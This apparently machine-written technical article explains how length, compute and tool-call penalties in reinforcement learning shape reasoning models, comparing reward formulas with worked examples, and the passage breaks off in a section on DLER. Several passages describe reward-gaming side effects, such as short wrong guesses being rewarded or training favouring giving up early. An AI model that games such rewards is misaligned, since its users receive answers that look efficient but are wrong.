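# How length and compute penalties in training change a language model's behaviour and variance

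## Why outputs grow long, and what a cost on length is meant to do

A language model writes its output one token at a time, where a token is a piece of text about the size of a word or part of a word. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it samples one. This repeats until the model produces a special end token, so every extra token requires another pass through the model. A length penalty is a term in the training reward that lowers the score of longer outputs. Developers use it mainly to save money and time, but changing the reward also changes what the model learns to do.

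Most of the length in current models' outputs is in the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. Models trained to write a long chain of thought are called reasoning models, and they use many tokens even on easy questions. *A Survey of Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Models* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an elementary-school maths problem on which the reasoning model QwQ-32B used 1,248 tokens, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size without the long reasoning, used 30. The survey also includes a transcript for a question about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. QwQ-32B reaches the answer of three bolts almost at once, then rereads the question, considers other units and other meanings of "half that much", checks for a trick, and gives the same answer.

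### Training on problems with checkable answers

Reasoning models get much of this habit from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths with a numerical result or code with test cases. The training software takes a question and samples a group of rollouts, which are complete outputs including the chain of thought. It scores each rollout, typically 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, then calculates its advantage, which is how much better or worse it scored than the others for the same prompt. The sign of the advantage determines whether the update makes that rollout more or less likely, and the size determines by how much. The software then samples again from the updated model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, for 10,400 steps, with 16 rollouts for each of 32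 questions at every step.

There are several ways to compute an advantage. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued for a simple one, which compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $k$ is the number of rollouts. If there are three rollouts and only the first is correct, its advantage is 1 − 0 = 1. Each wrong rollout has an advantage of 0 − ½ = −½, because the other two rewards average ½. If all three were correct, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

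Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that leaving a rollout's own reward out of the baseline keeps the estimate unbiased, because the baseline then does not depend on that rollout. DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is similar, but it subtracts the average reward of the whole group and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

In both methods, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. A pointless fourth check in a correct rollout gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem, so rewarding correctness alone only weakly discourages the check.

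### Why training lengthens outputs

The obvious explanation for longer outputs is that more reasoning gets more answers right. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes the role of a chain of thought as making the correct answer more probable. Where longer chains do this better, rollouts with positive advantages will be longer on average, so training will lengthen outputs even without a reward for length. This fits DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training while its average response length climbed steadily. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum output length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and length and accuracy both jumped, presumably because the old limit had been cutting off useful work.

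That is still a correlation, and rewarding length directly does not reproduce it. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), a length reward made a small vision-language model write much more, but its benchmark accuracy stayed roughly flat. Zhu and Li (2025) survey several studies in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* and conclude that very long chains do not consistently improve accuracy and that the best length varies by task.

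Some of the growth may be a side effect of how GRPO divides each rollout's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. If a wrong rollout has an advantage of −½, each token receives a push of −0.005 when the rollout is 100 tokens long, but only −0.0005 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Long wrong rollouts are therefore penalised less per token than short ones, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pointed out. Among correct rollouts, the same division favours the short ones. The net direction depends on how often the model is right. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) links high accuracy to shrinking responses and low accuracy to growing ones, and *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes a pressure to lengthen on hard training sets that lasts until the model solves most of the questions.

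When Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation, incorrect responses became much shorter and reasoning performance held up. They also found the length division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula does not contain it. But length still rose with reward under their corrected algorithm, so it is unclear how much of the growth the division causes. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports their diagnosis, since training on correct and incorrect responses together produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, however, describes the effect in GRPO itself as minor, because correct and incorrect rollouts roughly cancel, and finds it serious mainly in a variant called GSPO.

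Models also grew wordier before anyone trained them on checkable answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two replies people prefer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran this procedure on three preference datasets. The average reply grew from 59 tokens to 94 in dialogue, from 203 to 257 on technical questions, and from 100 to 230 on WebGPT, a set of long-form questions. They then grouped the replies by length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. On WebGPT, the rise within groups made up only 2% of the total gain, and nearly all the rest came from the shift to longer replies.

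Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only length. The resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, against 58% with the real reward model. They acknowledge that the simulated annotators who made these comparisons may have favoured length themselves. Lambert traces the bias to human raters, who tend to find longer answers more thorough and trustworthy when they are in a hurry, and the training matches the average rater. Developers have since learned to correct for this bias. For example, DeepSeek built the helpfulness reward model for R1 from pairs in which the preferred and rejected replies had comparable lengths.

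Outputs often grow longer during training, but not always. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), some models were trained on tasks without checkable answers, with the log-probability of a reference answer as the reward. Their chains of thought shrank to about 10 tokens and never lengthened again. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) saw outputs shorten on two maths benchmarks even in a control run with no length penalty. They suggest that their training problems may have been too easy, or that their models had so far only been trained to imitate a stronger model's outputs, without reinforcement learning. The length division may also have contributed, since they built on OpenRLHF, one of the five codebases that Liu and colleagues listed. Whatever the cause, compression, the fall in average output length relative to the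 model before the penalty, can overstate the penalty's effect. A fairer comparison is with the same training run at a penalty strength of zero, where penalty strength is the coefficient that sets how much extra length reduces the reward.

### The penalty as a regulariser

The reasons for penalising length are partly practical. Users wait longer for longer outputs, and Arora and Zanette note that even a rich company could end up serving a reasoning model at a loss. They also describe the penalty as regularisation towards answers that are short and still correct, which is the description that matters for the model's behaviour.

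A regulariser is a term added to a training objective to favour some solutions over others that fit the task equally well. A classical example is weight decay, which adds a small multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the training error. Suppose a model predicts the price of a house from two measurements of its floor area, made by two surveyors who almost always agree. The data fix the sum of the two weights at, say, 1, but barely constrain how it is divided between them. One sample of houses might yield weights of 50 and −49, and another −20 and 21, depending on where the surveyors disagreed. With weight decay, both samples give weights close to ½ and ½, though their sum is slightly below 1 because the added term shrinks the weights a little. A regulariser is usually meant to reduce the variance of the fitted model in this way, while introducing some bias.

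A length penalty has a similar effect on rollouts. In the earlier example, three correct rollouts each had a reward of 1, so their leave-one-out advantages were all zero and training favoured none of them. If a penalty changes the rewards to 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, from shortest to longest, the advantages become +0.15, 0 and −0.15, and training moves the model towards the shortest.

Arora and Zanette prove that the best model under their length-penalised reward still answers every prompt correctly, provided that the model can take on any distribution over responses and every prompt has at least one correct response. Their actual training, which consisted of 100 steps on 3,200 problems, was far from this ideal. The analogy with weight decay is also imperfect. Weight decay acts on a model's parameters, whereas a length penalty acts on its text, and a short text need not come from a simple or general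 method, since it may be a lucky guess.

### Three meanings of variance

The classical promise is easy to misapply here, because researchers use the word "variance" for at least three different things.

Variance between samples is how much one trained model's outputs differ when it answers the same question repeatedly. It exists because the software samples tokens at random, and it is large enough to affect benchmark scores. Lambert reports that when developers on the open Olmo 3 project evaluated 14 models three times each, the typical standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.22 on the broader MMLU.

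Variance between training runs is the difference among models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds or data samples. The two surveyors' weights varied in this sense. Measuring it requires training the model several times, which is expensive. The final reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about five days, and its successor trained for another 21 days on 224 GPUs.

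Variance in the gradient estimate is noise in the individual updates, which arises because each update is computed from only a few rollouts. The leave-one-out advantage compares each rollout with the others in its group to reduce this noise. To test how much noise reduction helps, Ahmadian and colleagues varied a PPO setting that trades noise in the updates for bias. The unbiased version, which was also the noisiest, got the highest reward. Their explanation is that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens, so its updates are not very noisy to begin with.

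Most evidence on length penalties concerns variance between samples from the same model, whereas classical regularisation is meant to reduce variance between training runs. Suppose five models are trained separately with the same penalty, and each always gives the same answer to a question. If three answer 12 and the other two answer 15, there is no variance between samples from any one model, but there is a good deal between runs. Evidence that a penalised model answers more consistently therefore does not show that the penalty reduces variance between runs, as weight decay does in regression.

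### Two other terms in the objective

Training objectives often combine a length penalty with other terms that affect length, such as a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In language-model training, it is usually the average, over outputs sampled from the current model, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the current model gives an output and the probability a frozen reference model gives it. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the current model favours text that is unlikely under the reference. A KL penalty is therefore also a regulariser, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. It can shorten outputs as well. When Singhal and colleagues tripled its strength, the average WebGPT reply fell from 230 tokens to 120.

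Developers of reasoning models now often leave out the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model is reliable only on text close to what it learned from, so letting the language model drift away from such text is dangerous, but a program that checks answers works on any text. Arora and Zanette kept a small KL penalty in all their reinforcement learning runs, so the models they trained with a length penalty had two regularisers.

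Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible outputs. It is zero if one output has all the probability and highest if all are equally likely. Some developers add a small reward for entropy to keep the model trying different outputs. For example, the training loss in *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) combines a leave-one-out advantage with an entropy bonus and a KL penalty. Entropy is similar to variance between samples but not the same, because a model that words one answer in a thousand different ways has high entropy even though its answers are consistent.

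Whether a length penalty produces anything like the classical trade-off is an empirical question made up of several smaller ones. Which formulas do developers use, and when does training with them fail? How much accuracy is lost when outputs get shorter, both on the training tasks and on kinds of tasks not seen in training? Does the model take shortcuts or refuse more often, and does its chain of thought still show what determined the answer? Do repeated samples agree more, and if so, is the answer they agree on correct? Does the model stop finding solutions it could find before? And if a length penalty reliably shifts behaviour, could developers use one deliberately to control it?

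## The forms a penalty takes

A length penalty combines the correctness of a rollout's answer and the rollout's token count into one score. Developers use many formulas for this, and the choice determines which outputs training affects. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $n$ the number of tokens in the rollout, $R$ its reward and $\alpha$ the penalty strength, which some papers write as $\beta$ or $\lambda$.

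Suppose a model produces four rollouts for one question. Three are correct and use 1,000, 2,000 and 6,000 tokens, and the fourth is wrong and uses 3,000. Without a penalty, each correct rollout scores 1 and the wrong one scores 0.

### Prices, limits and targets

The plainest rule subtracts a fixed cost for every token:

$$R = c - \alpha n$$

At a penalty of 0.08 per thousand tokens, the four rollouts score 0.92, 0.84, 0.52 and −0.24. The penalty applies to every output, right or wrong, and each token lowers the score by the same amount. A correct answer scores below a wrong one if it is longer by more than $1/\alpha$ tokens. That threshold is 12,500 tokens here, so no correct answer in this group can score below the wrong one. At 0.4 per thousand, the threshold falls to 2,500 tokens, and the 6,000-token correct rollout scores −1.4, below the wrong one's −1.2.

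Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, set a hard limit of $L$ tokens instead:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the first } L \text{ tokens contain a correct final answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The software cuts off the 6,000-token rollout before it reaches its answer, so it scores the same as the wrong one. The other two correct rollouts tie, so the reward doesn't favour the shorter one. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as penalising only responses that would have gone over the budget. But lengths vary from sample to sample. If a question usually takes 3,500 tokens and sometimes 4,500, shortening all the rollouts a little raises the average reward, because fewer overrun.

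A limit far below the model's usual length would turn most of its correct answers into failures, so Hou and colleagues also tried lowering the limit in stages, from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000 tokens. They started each new stage from the saved version of the model with the shortest outputs, considering only versions whose accuracy on two older AIME exams had fallen by no more than a tenth. They stated the limit in the prompt during training.

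The cost can instead rise gradually as a rollout approaches the limit. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, start from a penalty that applies only in a buffer, the last $B$ tokens before the maximum length $L$:

$$R = c - \alpha\,\frac{n-(L-B)}{B} \qquad \text{for } L-B < n \le L$$

With $L$ = 8,000, $B$ = 4,000 and a strength of 1, the penalty is 0 up to 4,000 tokens and rises to 1 at 8,000. The 6,000-token rollout loses half its reward and the other three lose nothing.

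Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, wanted users to be able to choose the length. During training, the software picks a target $T$ at random from a range and adds an instruction to the prompt to think for that many tokens. The reward in *L1* falls with the distance from the target in either direction:

$$R = c - \alpha\,|T - n|$$

With a penalty of 0.1 for every thousand tokens above or below a target of 2,000, the four rollouts score 0.9, 1, 0.6 and −0.1. With a target of 6,000 they would score 0.5, 0.6, 1 and −0.3, so the longest correct rollout would score highest. The penalty trains the model to match the length given in the prompt and does not in itself favour short responses. In a second version, L1-Max, the target is a maximum.

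A user who sets a number of tokens has to guess how hard the question is. *E1* lets the user set relative effort instead, and at the highest effort the number of tokens adapts to the problem's difficulty.

### Comparing a rollout with others on the same question

A cost of 0.08 per thousand tokens is negligible on a question that takes 200 tokens and severe on one that takes 10,000. Several rules avoid this by comparing each rollout with others on the same question. Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, locate it between the shortest and longest rollouts in its group:

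$$s = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{n - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}$$

The shortest rollout has $s$ = ½ and the longest has $s$ = −½. A correct rollout receives $R = 1 + \alpha s$, and a wrong one receives $R = \alpha \min(0, s)$. A wrong rollout therefore loses reward if it falls in the longer half of the range but gains nothing by being short. If all the rollouts have the same length, the length term is zero.

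In the example, the correct rollouts have $s$ values of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.5. The wrong one has 0.1, which the rule replaces with 0. With $\alpha$ = 1, the scores are 1.5, 1.3, 0.5 and 0. A correct rollout can score below a wrong one only if $\alpha$ is greater than 2.

Because the scale runs from the shortest rollout to the longest, small differences in length can have large effects. If a group contains only two correct rollouts, of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens, their $s$ values are ½ and −½, the same as for 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. An outlier shrinks the differences between the other rollouts. If the wrong rollout in the example had 21,000 tokens, the $s$ values of the correct ones would be 0.5, 0.45 and 0.25, and the first two would be penalised almost equally.

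Arora and Zanette also compare rollouts within a group, but measure length against the correct ones only:

$$R = c\left[1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{n - \mu}{d}\right)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct rollouts' lengths. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends, so an extremely long rollout loses only slightly more than a moderately long one. In the example, $\mu$ is 3,000 and $d$ is about 2,160. The longest rollout is 1.39 standard deviations above the mean, where the sigmoid is about 0.80, so a penalty strength of 0.2 lowers its score by 0.16. The four scores are about 0.94, 0.92, 0.84 and 0.

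Arora and Zanette require $\alpha$ to be below 1, so the quantity in square brackets is always positive. Wrong answers score 0 at any length, so a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one.

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *O1-Pruner*, compare each rollout with the output of the original model:

$$R = \frac{\bar n_{\text{ref}}}{n} - 1 + w\,(c - \bar c_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\bar n_{\text{ref}}$ and $\bar c_{\text{ref}}$ are the original model's average length and average accuracy on the question, and $w$ is the weight on accuracy. The penalty comes from a constrained problem, shortening outputs without letting accuracy fall below the original model's. The constraint was then turned into a term weighted by $w$, so a larger $w$ makes the length penalty weaker relative to the accuracy term.

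They train on rollouts sampled from the original model in advance, so the four rollouts in the example can serve as their own reference. Their average length is 3,000 tokens and their accuracy is 0.75. With $w$ = 1, the scores are 2.25, 0.75, −0.25 and −0.75. With $w$ below 0.5, the wrong rollout would score higher than the 6,000-token correct one.

Under this rule, a wrong answer earns more the shorter it is, with no upper limit. With the same reference averages, a wrong guess of 100 tokens would earn 29 from the length term alone. It would score higher than even the 1,000-token correct rollout unless $w$ were above 27. Sampling the rollouts in advance reduces this risk, because training can only reward guesses that the original model already makes.

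### Charging less on hard questions

Arora and Zanette normalise lengths separately for each question so that the penalty does not fall disproportionately on long chains of thought for hard problems. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, object that this still penalises long answers to problems that need them. Normalising puts the same pressure on every question, rather than less on the hard ones. If a question has exactly two correct rollouts, their normalised lengths are always −1 and +1. Under the sigmoid rule at a strength of 0.2, their penalties therefore differ by 0.09, whether the rollouts have 300 and 600 tokens or 7,000 and 10,000.

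Ling and colleagues give correct answers a bonus that shrinks as they get longer:

$$R = c\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{n^{\gamma}}\right)$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how quickly the bonus shrinks as a rollout gets longer. With $\alpha$ = 4 and $\gamma$ = 0.5, the difference in reward between correct rollouts of 300 and 600 tokens is 0.07. Between correct rollouts of 7,000 and 10,000 tokens it is 0.008, so at those lengths the reward depends almost entirely on correctness. The four rollouts in the example score 1.13, 1.09, 1.05 and 0.

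This rule uses length as a proxy for difficulty, which is questionable for models whose answers need shortening. If a model gives needlessly long answers to easy questions, as QwQ-32B does, the bonus varies least among its longest answers, which have the most to cut.

Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, measure difficulty by how often the model succeeds. Their Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) multiplies the cost per token by the solve rate $p$, the share of correct rollouts in the group:

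$$R = c - \alpha\, n \max\!\left(p, \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

$K$ is the number of rollouts, and the $1/K$ keeps a small penalty on questions that no rollout solves. In the example, $p$ is 0.75, so a penalty of 0.08 per thousand tokens becomes 0.06, and the scores are 0.94, 0.88, 0.64 and −0.18. If only the 6,000-token rollout had been correct, $p$ would be 0.25 and that rollout would score 0.88, compared with 0.52 under the fixed penalty.

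The solve rate requires no extra computation, since the software has already scored the group, but it is noisy when the group is small. With groups of four, a question that the model solves half the time will look fully solved in one of every 16 groups. Xiang and colleagues recommend a much larger $K$.

The main experiments used a penalty strength of only 10⁻⁷. The exact scale is unclear because the formula uses the same letter for the length and a normalising constant. If 10⁻⁷ is the penalty per token, 10,000 tokens add a penalty of at most 0.001. At that strength, the penalty can change the ranking only among correct rollouts or among wrong ones.

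Apriel-Reasoner applies the same idea to the buffer. Pardinas and colleagues multiply a correct rollout's penalty by $p^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ = 1. A wrong rollout receives the full penalty, as does one that reaches the maximum length without finishing. If the buffer runs from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the longest correct rollout loses 0.75 × 0.5 and scores 0.63. Even at 8,000 tokens, a finished correct rollout would still score $1-p$, which is positive whenever the group contains a wrong answer.

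That guarantee assumes the task reward is 0 or 1. Pardinas and colleagues also train on instruction-following tasks, where the reward is the fraction of requirements the output meets. A short output that meets nine of ten requirements can then score higher than a long one that meets all ten.

### Letting training set the strength

All these rules leave the developer to choose a penalty strength or a limit, often without knowing how much compression it will cause. In Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, the developer chooses a target $T$ for the average length, and the training software adjusts the strength until outputs meet it. The task reward $r$ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one:

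$$R = \text{clip}\!\left[r - \alpha \max\!\left(0, \frac{n}{T} - 1\right),\, -1,\, 1\right]$$

The clip keeps the result between −1 and 1. After each update to the model, the software also updates the strength:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \eta\left(\frac{\bar n}{T} - 1\right)$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average length in the batch and $\eta$ is a step size. The strength $\alpha$ rises when outputs are too long on average and falls when they are too short, but always stays between 0 and 1. In optimisation theory, $\alpha$ is a Lagrange multiplier, which can be thought of as the penalty strength at which a constraint is just satisfied.

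With $T$ = 4,000 and $\alpha$ = 0.1, the four rollouts score 1, 1, 0.95 and −1. The length term also applies to wrong answers, but it has no effect because they already score −1 and scores are clipped at −1. A correct answer can also score −1 if it is long enough, which happens at 12,000 tokens when $\alpha$ is at its maximum of 1.

A short output gets no bonus, but it lowers the average length. The four rollouts average 3,000 tokens, so with $\eta$ = 0.005 the penalty strength would fall from 0.1 to 0.09875, even though one rollout was well over the target. Short answers to some questions can therefore offset long answers to others.

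Li and colleagues first considered the same reward without the $\max$, which would give a bonus for every token below the target. They rejected it because it could encourage answers too short to be right. It would also amount to the plain per-token penalty, at a rate of $\alpha/T$, because the advantage calculation subtracts the group's average reward and so cancels the constant part.

### What the rules treat differently

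The table gives the scores for the example. Only the order and spacing within each row matter, because advantages compare rollouts within one group.

| Rule and setting | Correct, 1,000 | Correct, 2,000 | Correct, 6,000 | Wrong, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cost per token, 0.08 per thousand | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.52 | −0.24 |
| Hard limit of 4,000 (Hou and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
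| Target of 2,000, 0.1 per thousand (Aggarwal and Welleck) | 0.90 | 1 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Position in the group, strength 1 (Kimi Team and colleagues) | 1.50 | 1.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sigmoid, strength 0.2 (Arora and Zanette) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Ratio to original model, accuracy weight 1 (Luo and colleagues) | 2.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Fading bonus, strength 4 (Ling and colleagues) | 1.13 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 0 |
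| Cost times solve rate, 0.08 per thousand (Xiang and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.64 | −0.18 |
| Buffer from 4,000 to 8,000 (Pardinas and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Average target of 4,000, strength 0.1 (Li and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | −1 |

Whether a rule penalises wrong answers for length matters most when every answer in the group is wrong. Suppose three wrong rollouts have 1,000, 2,000 and 6,000 tokens. The sigmoid rule and the fading bonus give all three 0, so the model learns nothing from the question. A per-token penalty, with or without the solve rate, ranks the shortest highest, so training favours giving up early. The Kimi rule, at strength 1, gives 0, 0 and −0.5, which discourages only the longest.

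One argument for applying the penalty to wrong answers is that a failed attempt uses as much compute as a successful one of the same length. Pardinas and colleagues impose the full penalty on unfinished rollouts to stop the model from using up its budget. But a short failure is better than a long one only if the model could not have answered the question. If a longer attempt would have succeeded, rewarding the short one teaches the model to stop too soon. When every rollout in a group fails, there is no way to tell from the rewards which case applies.

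The penalties also differ in how they treat outputs that are already short. The hard limit, the buffer and LEASH treat the 1,000- and 2,000-token rollouts alike, because they act only on length above a threshold. Most of the other rules always favour the shorter of two correct answers, even if the only thing left to cut is the working itself. The target in L1 is the exception, since it can penalise an answer for being too short.

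A plain per-token penalty, L1's target and O1-Pruner's ratio do not guarantee that correct answers score higher than wrong ones. Even under a rule that does, training can make a correct answer less likely. Under the Kimi rule, the correct 6,000-token rollout scores 0.5 and the other three average 0.93, so its leave-one-out advantage is −0.43 and training discourages it. Under the sigmoid rule at strength 0.2, its advantage is +0.22, so training still reinforces it.

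All of these rules give a rollout a single score, which applies equally to every token in it. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and Hu, 2026) instead describes a method that penalises some tokens more than others. The method builds on an earlier one that marks a stretch of each correct rollout and lowers the reward of each token there by $\beta n/H$, where $\beta$ is the penalty strength, set to 0.1, $n$ is the length of the whole rollout, and $H$ is the fixed width to which the software pads rollouts.

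A small text classifier then labels each chunk of the chain of thought by what it does. Chen and colleagues multiply the penalty by 0.9 where the model is reasoning or working out constraints, and leave it unchanged where the model is calculating or revising its approach. They multiply it by 1.1 for a chunk that contains an exact repeat of an earlier sentence. If a 6,000-token rollout had $H$ = 12,000, the basic penalty would be 0.05 per affected token, with 0.045 for reasoning and 0.055 for repetition. These differences are small, and the increase does not apply to a check that repeats an earlier one in new words.

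### Costs on computation steps and tool calls

The number of tokens is only an approximate measure of computation. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the computation used for attention grows with the square of the output's length. A fixed penalty per token therefore under-penalises long outputs relative to the computation they use.

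Penalties on computation are also older than reasoning models. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a network update its internal state several times before moving on to the next input. After each update, the network produces a halting value between 0 and 1, and it moves on once these values add up to almost 1. Graves added what he called a ponder cost to the training loss:

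$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \tau \sum_t (N_t + \rho_t)$$

$N_t$ is the number of updates at input $t$, and $\tau$ is the penalty strength. The remainder $\rho_t$ is 1 minus the sum of the halting values before the last one. If the values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the network stops after three updates, the remainder is 0.2, and the ponder cost is 3.2.

The ponder cost includes the remainder because $N_t$ changes only in whole steps, so its gradient is no help in training. Shrinking the remainder means raising the earlier halting values, which eventually lets the network stop an update sooner. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore reduce the ponder cost, whereas a penalty on sampled text needs reinforcement learning. Graves found the method sensitive to $\tau$ and suggested finding a way to set the trade-off automatically, which LEASH attempts for text length.

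For models that use tools, much of the computation may take place outside the model. A tool call is a request to another program, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The request may take only a few tokens but start an expensive job. If $m$ is the number of calls and $\kappa$ the price of each, the simplest cost is:

$$R = c - \kappa m$$

A fixed penalty per tool call has the same weakness as a fixed penalty per token. If a correct answer is worth 1 and each call subtracts 0.25, a correct answer that used five calls scores −0.25, while a wrong guess that used none scores 0. *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by multiplying the reward for correctness by a factor that depends on the number of calls, so a wrong answer gets zero reward however few calls it makes. The version for group-based training uses the fewest calls in any correct rollout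 as its estimate of how many the question needs.

Penalizing one resource can also shift work onto another. If training penalizes only tokens, a model can use fewer of them by handing calculations to a code interpreter. A penalty only on tool calls may lead it to do the calculations in its chain of thought, or to answer from memory when it should have looked something up.

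## How the penalty acts on training, and how training fails

A reward rule ranks the rollouts in a group, but how strongly that ranking changes the model depends on the training algorithm. The algorithm turns the rewards into advantages, averages the contributions of thousands of tokens, and limits how far one update can move any token's probability. Each of these steps can strengthen or weaken the effect of a length penalty, even when the penalty itself stays the same.

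### When the penalty strength stops mattering

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can cancel the effect of changing the penalty's strength. The three correct rollouts in the earlier example have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, from shortest to longest. Their standard deviation is about 0.082, so their advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. If the penalty were ten times weaker, the rewards would be 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98. The standard deviation would also be ten times smaller, so the advantages would be the same. Without the division, the leave-one-out advantage of the shortest rollout would fall from 0.15 to 0.015.

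Arora and Zanette work out the case where every rollout is correct and the rewards are spread uniformly between $1-\alpha$ and 1. The mean is then $1-\alpha/2$ and the standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$. The shortest rollout has a reward of 1, so its advantage is:

$$\hat A = \frac{1-(1-\alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \frac{\sqrt{12}}{2} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$$

The penalty strength $\alpha$ cancels out for any spread, because changing $\alpha$ scales the differences in reward and their standard deviation by the same factor. The uniform spread matters only for the value √3.

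An advantage of 1.73 is larger than the advantage of 1 that a correct rollout gets, without a penalty, on a question the model answers correctly half the time. Training therefore reinforces the shortest of many correct answers to an easy question more than a correct answer to a harder one. If training divided by the standard deviation, even a penalty strength of 10⁻⁷, like the one Xiang and colleagues used, would have the same effect on fully solved questions as a strength of 0.1.

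The penalty's strength still matters in groups that contain both right and wrong answers, because the reward gap between them accounts for most of the standard deviation. If half the rollouts are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so a penalty of 0.1 lowers a rollout's advantage by roughly 0.2. The developer can't control the pressure from questions the model always gets right, and these become more common as training succeeds.

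When Arora and Zanette added the division to their own method, response length fell rapidly and accuracy fell sharply. They think the model could not adapt to such a large cut. They use the plain leave-one-out advantage instead, which keeps the pressure proportional to the penalty strength. A developer can still set the strength too high. At 0.4, the highest value they tried, outputs again shortened very quickly, and accuracy dropped more than at lower settings. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different rule. At a strength of 1, responses became much shorter but the model improved little over its starting point. Performance rose as the strength was lowered, then levelled off. The chosen setting was 0.33, near the start of that plateau.

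### How the loss averages over tokens

The next operation combines the token losses into one update. GRPO averages them within each response first, so every response has the same total weight. Some implementations instead average over all the tokens from all the responses, which gives every token the same weight, so a response of 6,000 tokens counts six times as much as one of 1,000.

Suppose two correct rollouts have 1,000 and 6,000 tokens, and a length penalty gives them advantages of +0.15 and −0.15. If the loss is averaged within each response, each token has a weight of +0.00015 in the short rollout and −0.000025 in the long one, so the penalty is weakest per token on the rollouts it is meant to discourage. If the loss is averaged over all tokens, the weights per token are equal in size, and the long rollout has six times the total weight because it has six times as many tokens.

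Dividing each response's loss by its length dilutes the length penalty and also weakens the training signal against long wrong answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues removed this division in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Averaging per token also affects length, because a long correct rollout on a hard question will dominate the update and push the model towards longer outputs. A developer who changes the averaging for an unrelated reason therefore also changes how the length penalty acts, so the same penalty strength can have different effects in two codebases.

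Without a length penalty, training can make responses either shorter or longer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO with no length penalty shortened responses almost to nothing. Under the paper's fuller reward, removing only the length penalty made responses grow without limit, and restoring it kept their length stable. A length penalty is therefore not the only possible cause of a collapse in length, and it can sometimes keep training stable.

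### Three problems under a hard limit

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that poor optimisation causes most of the accuracy loss attributed to length penalties. To test this, the NVIDIA team used a very simple penalty, a hard limit of 4,000 tokens, and looked for problems in training other than the penalty. They trained 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on competition maths with 16 rollouts per question.

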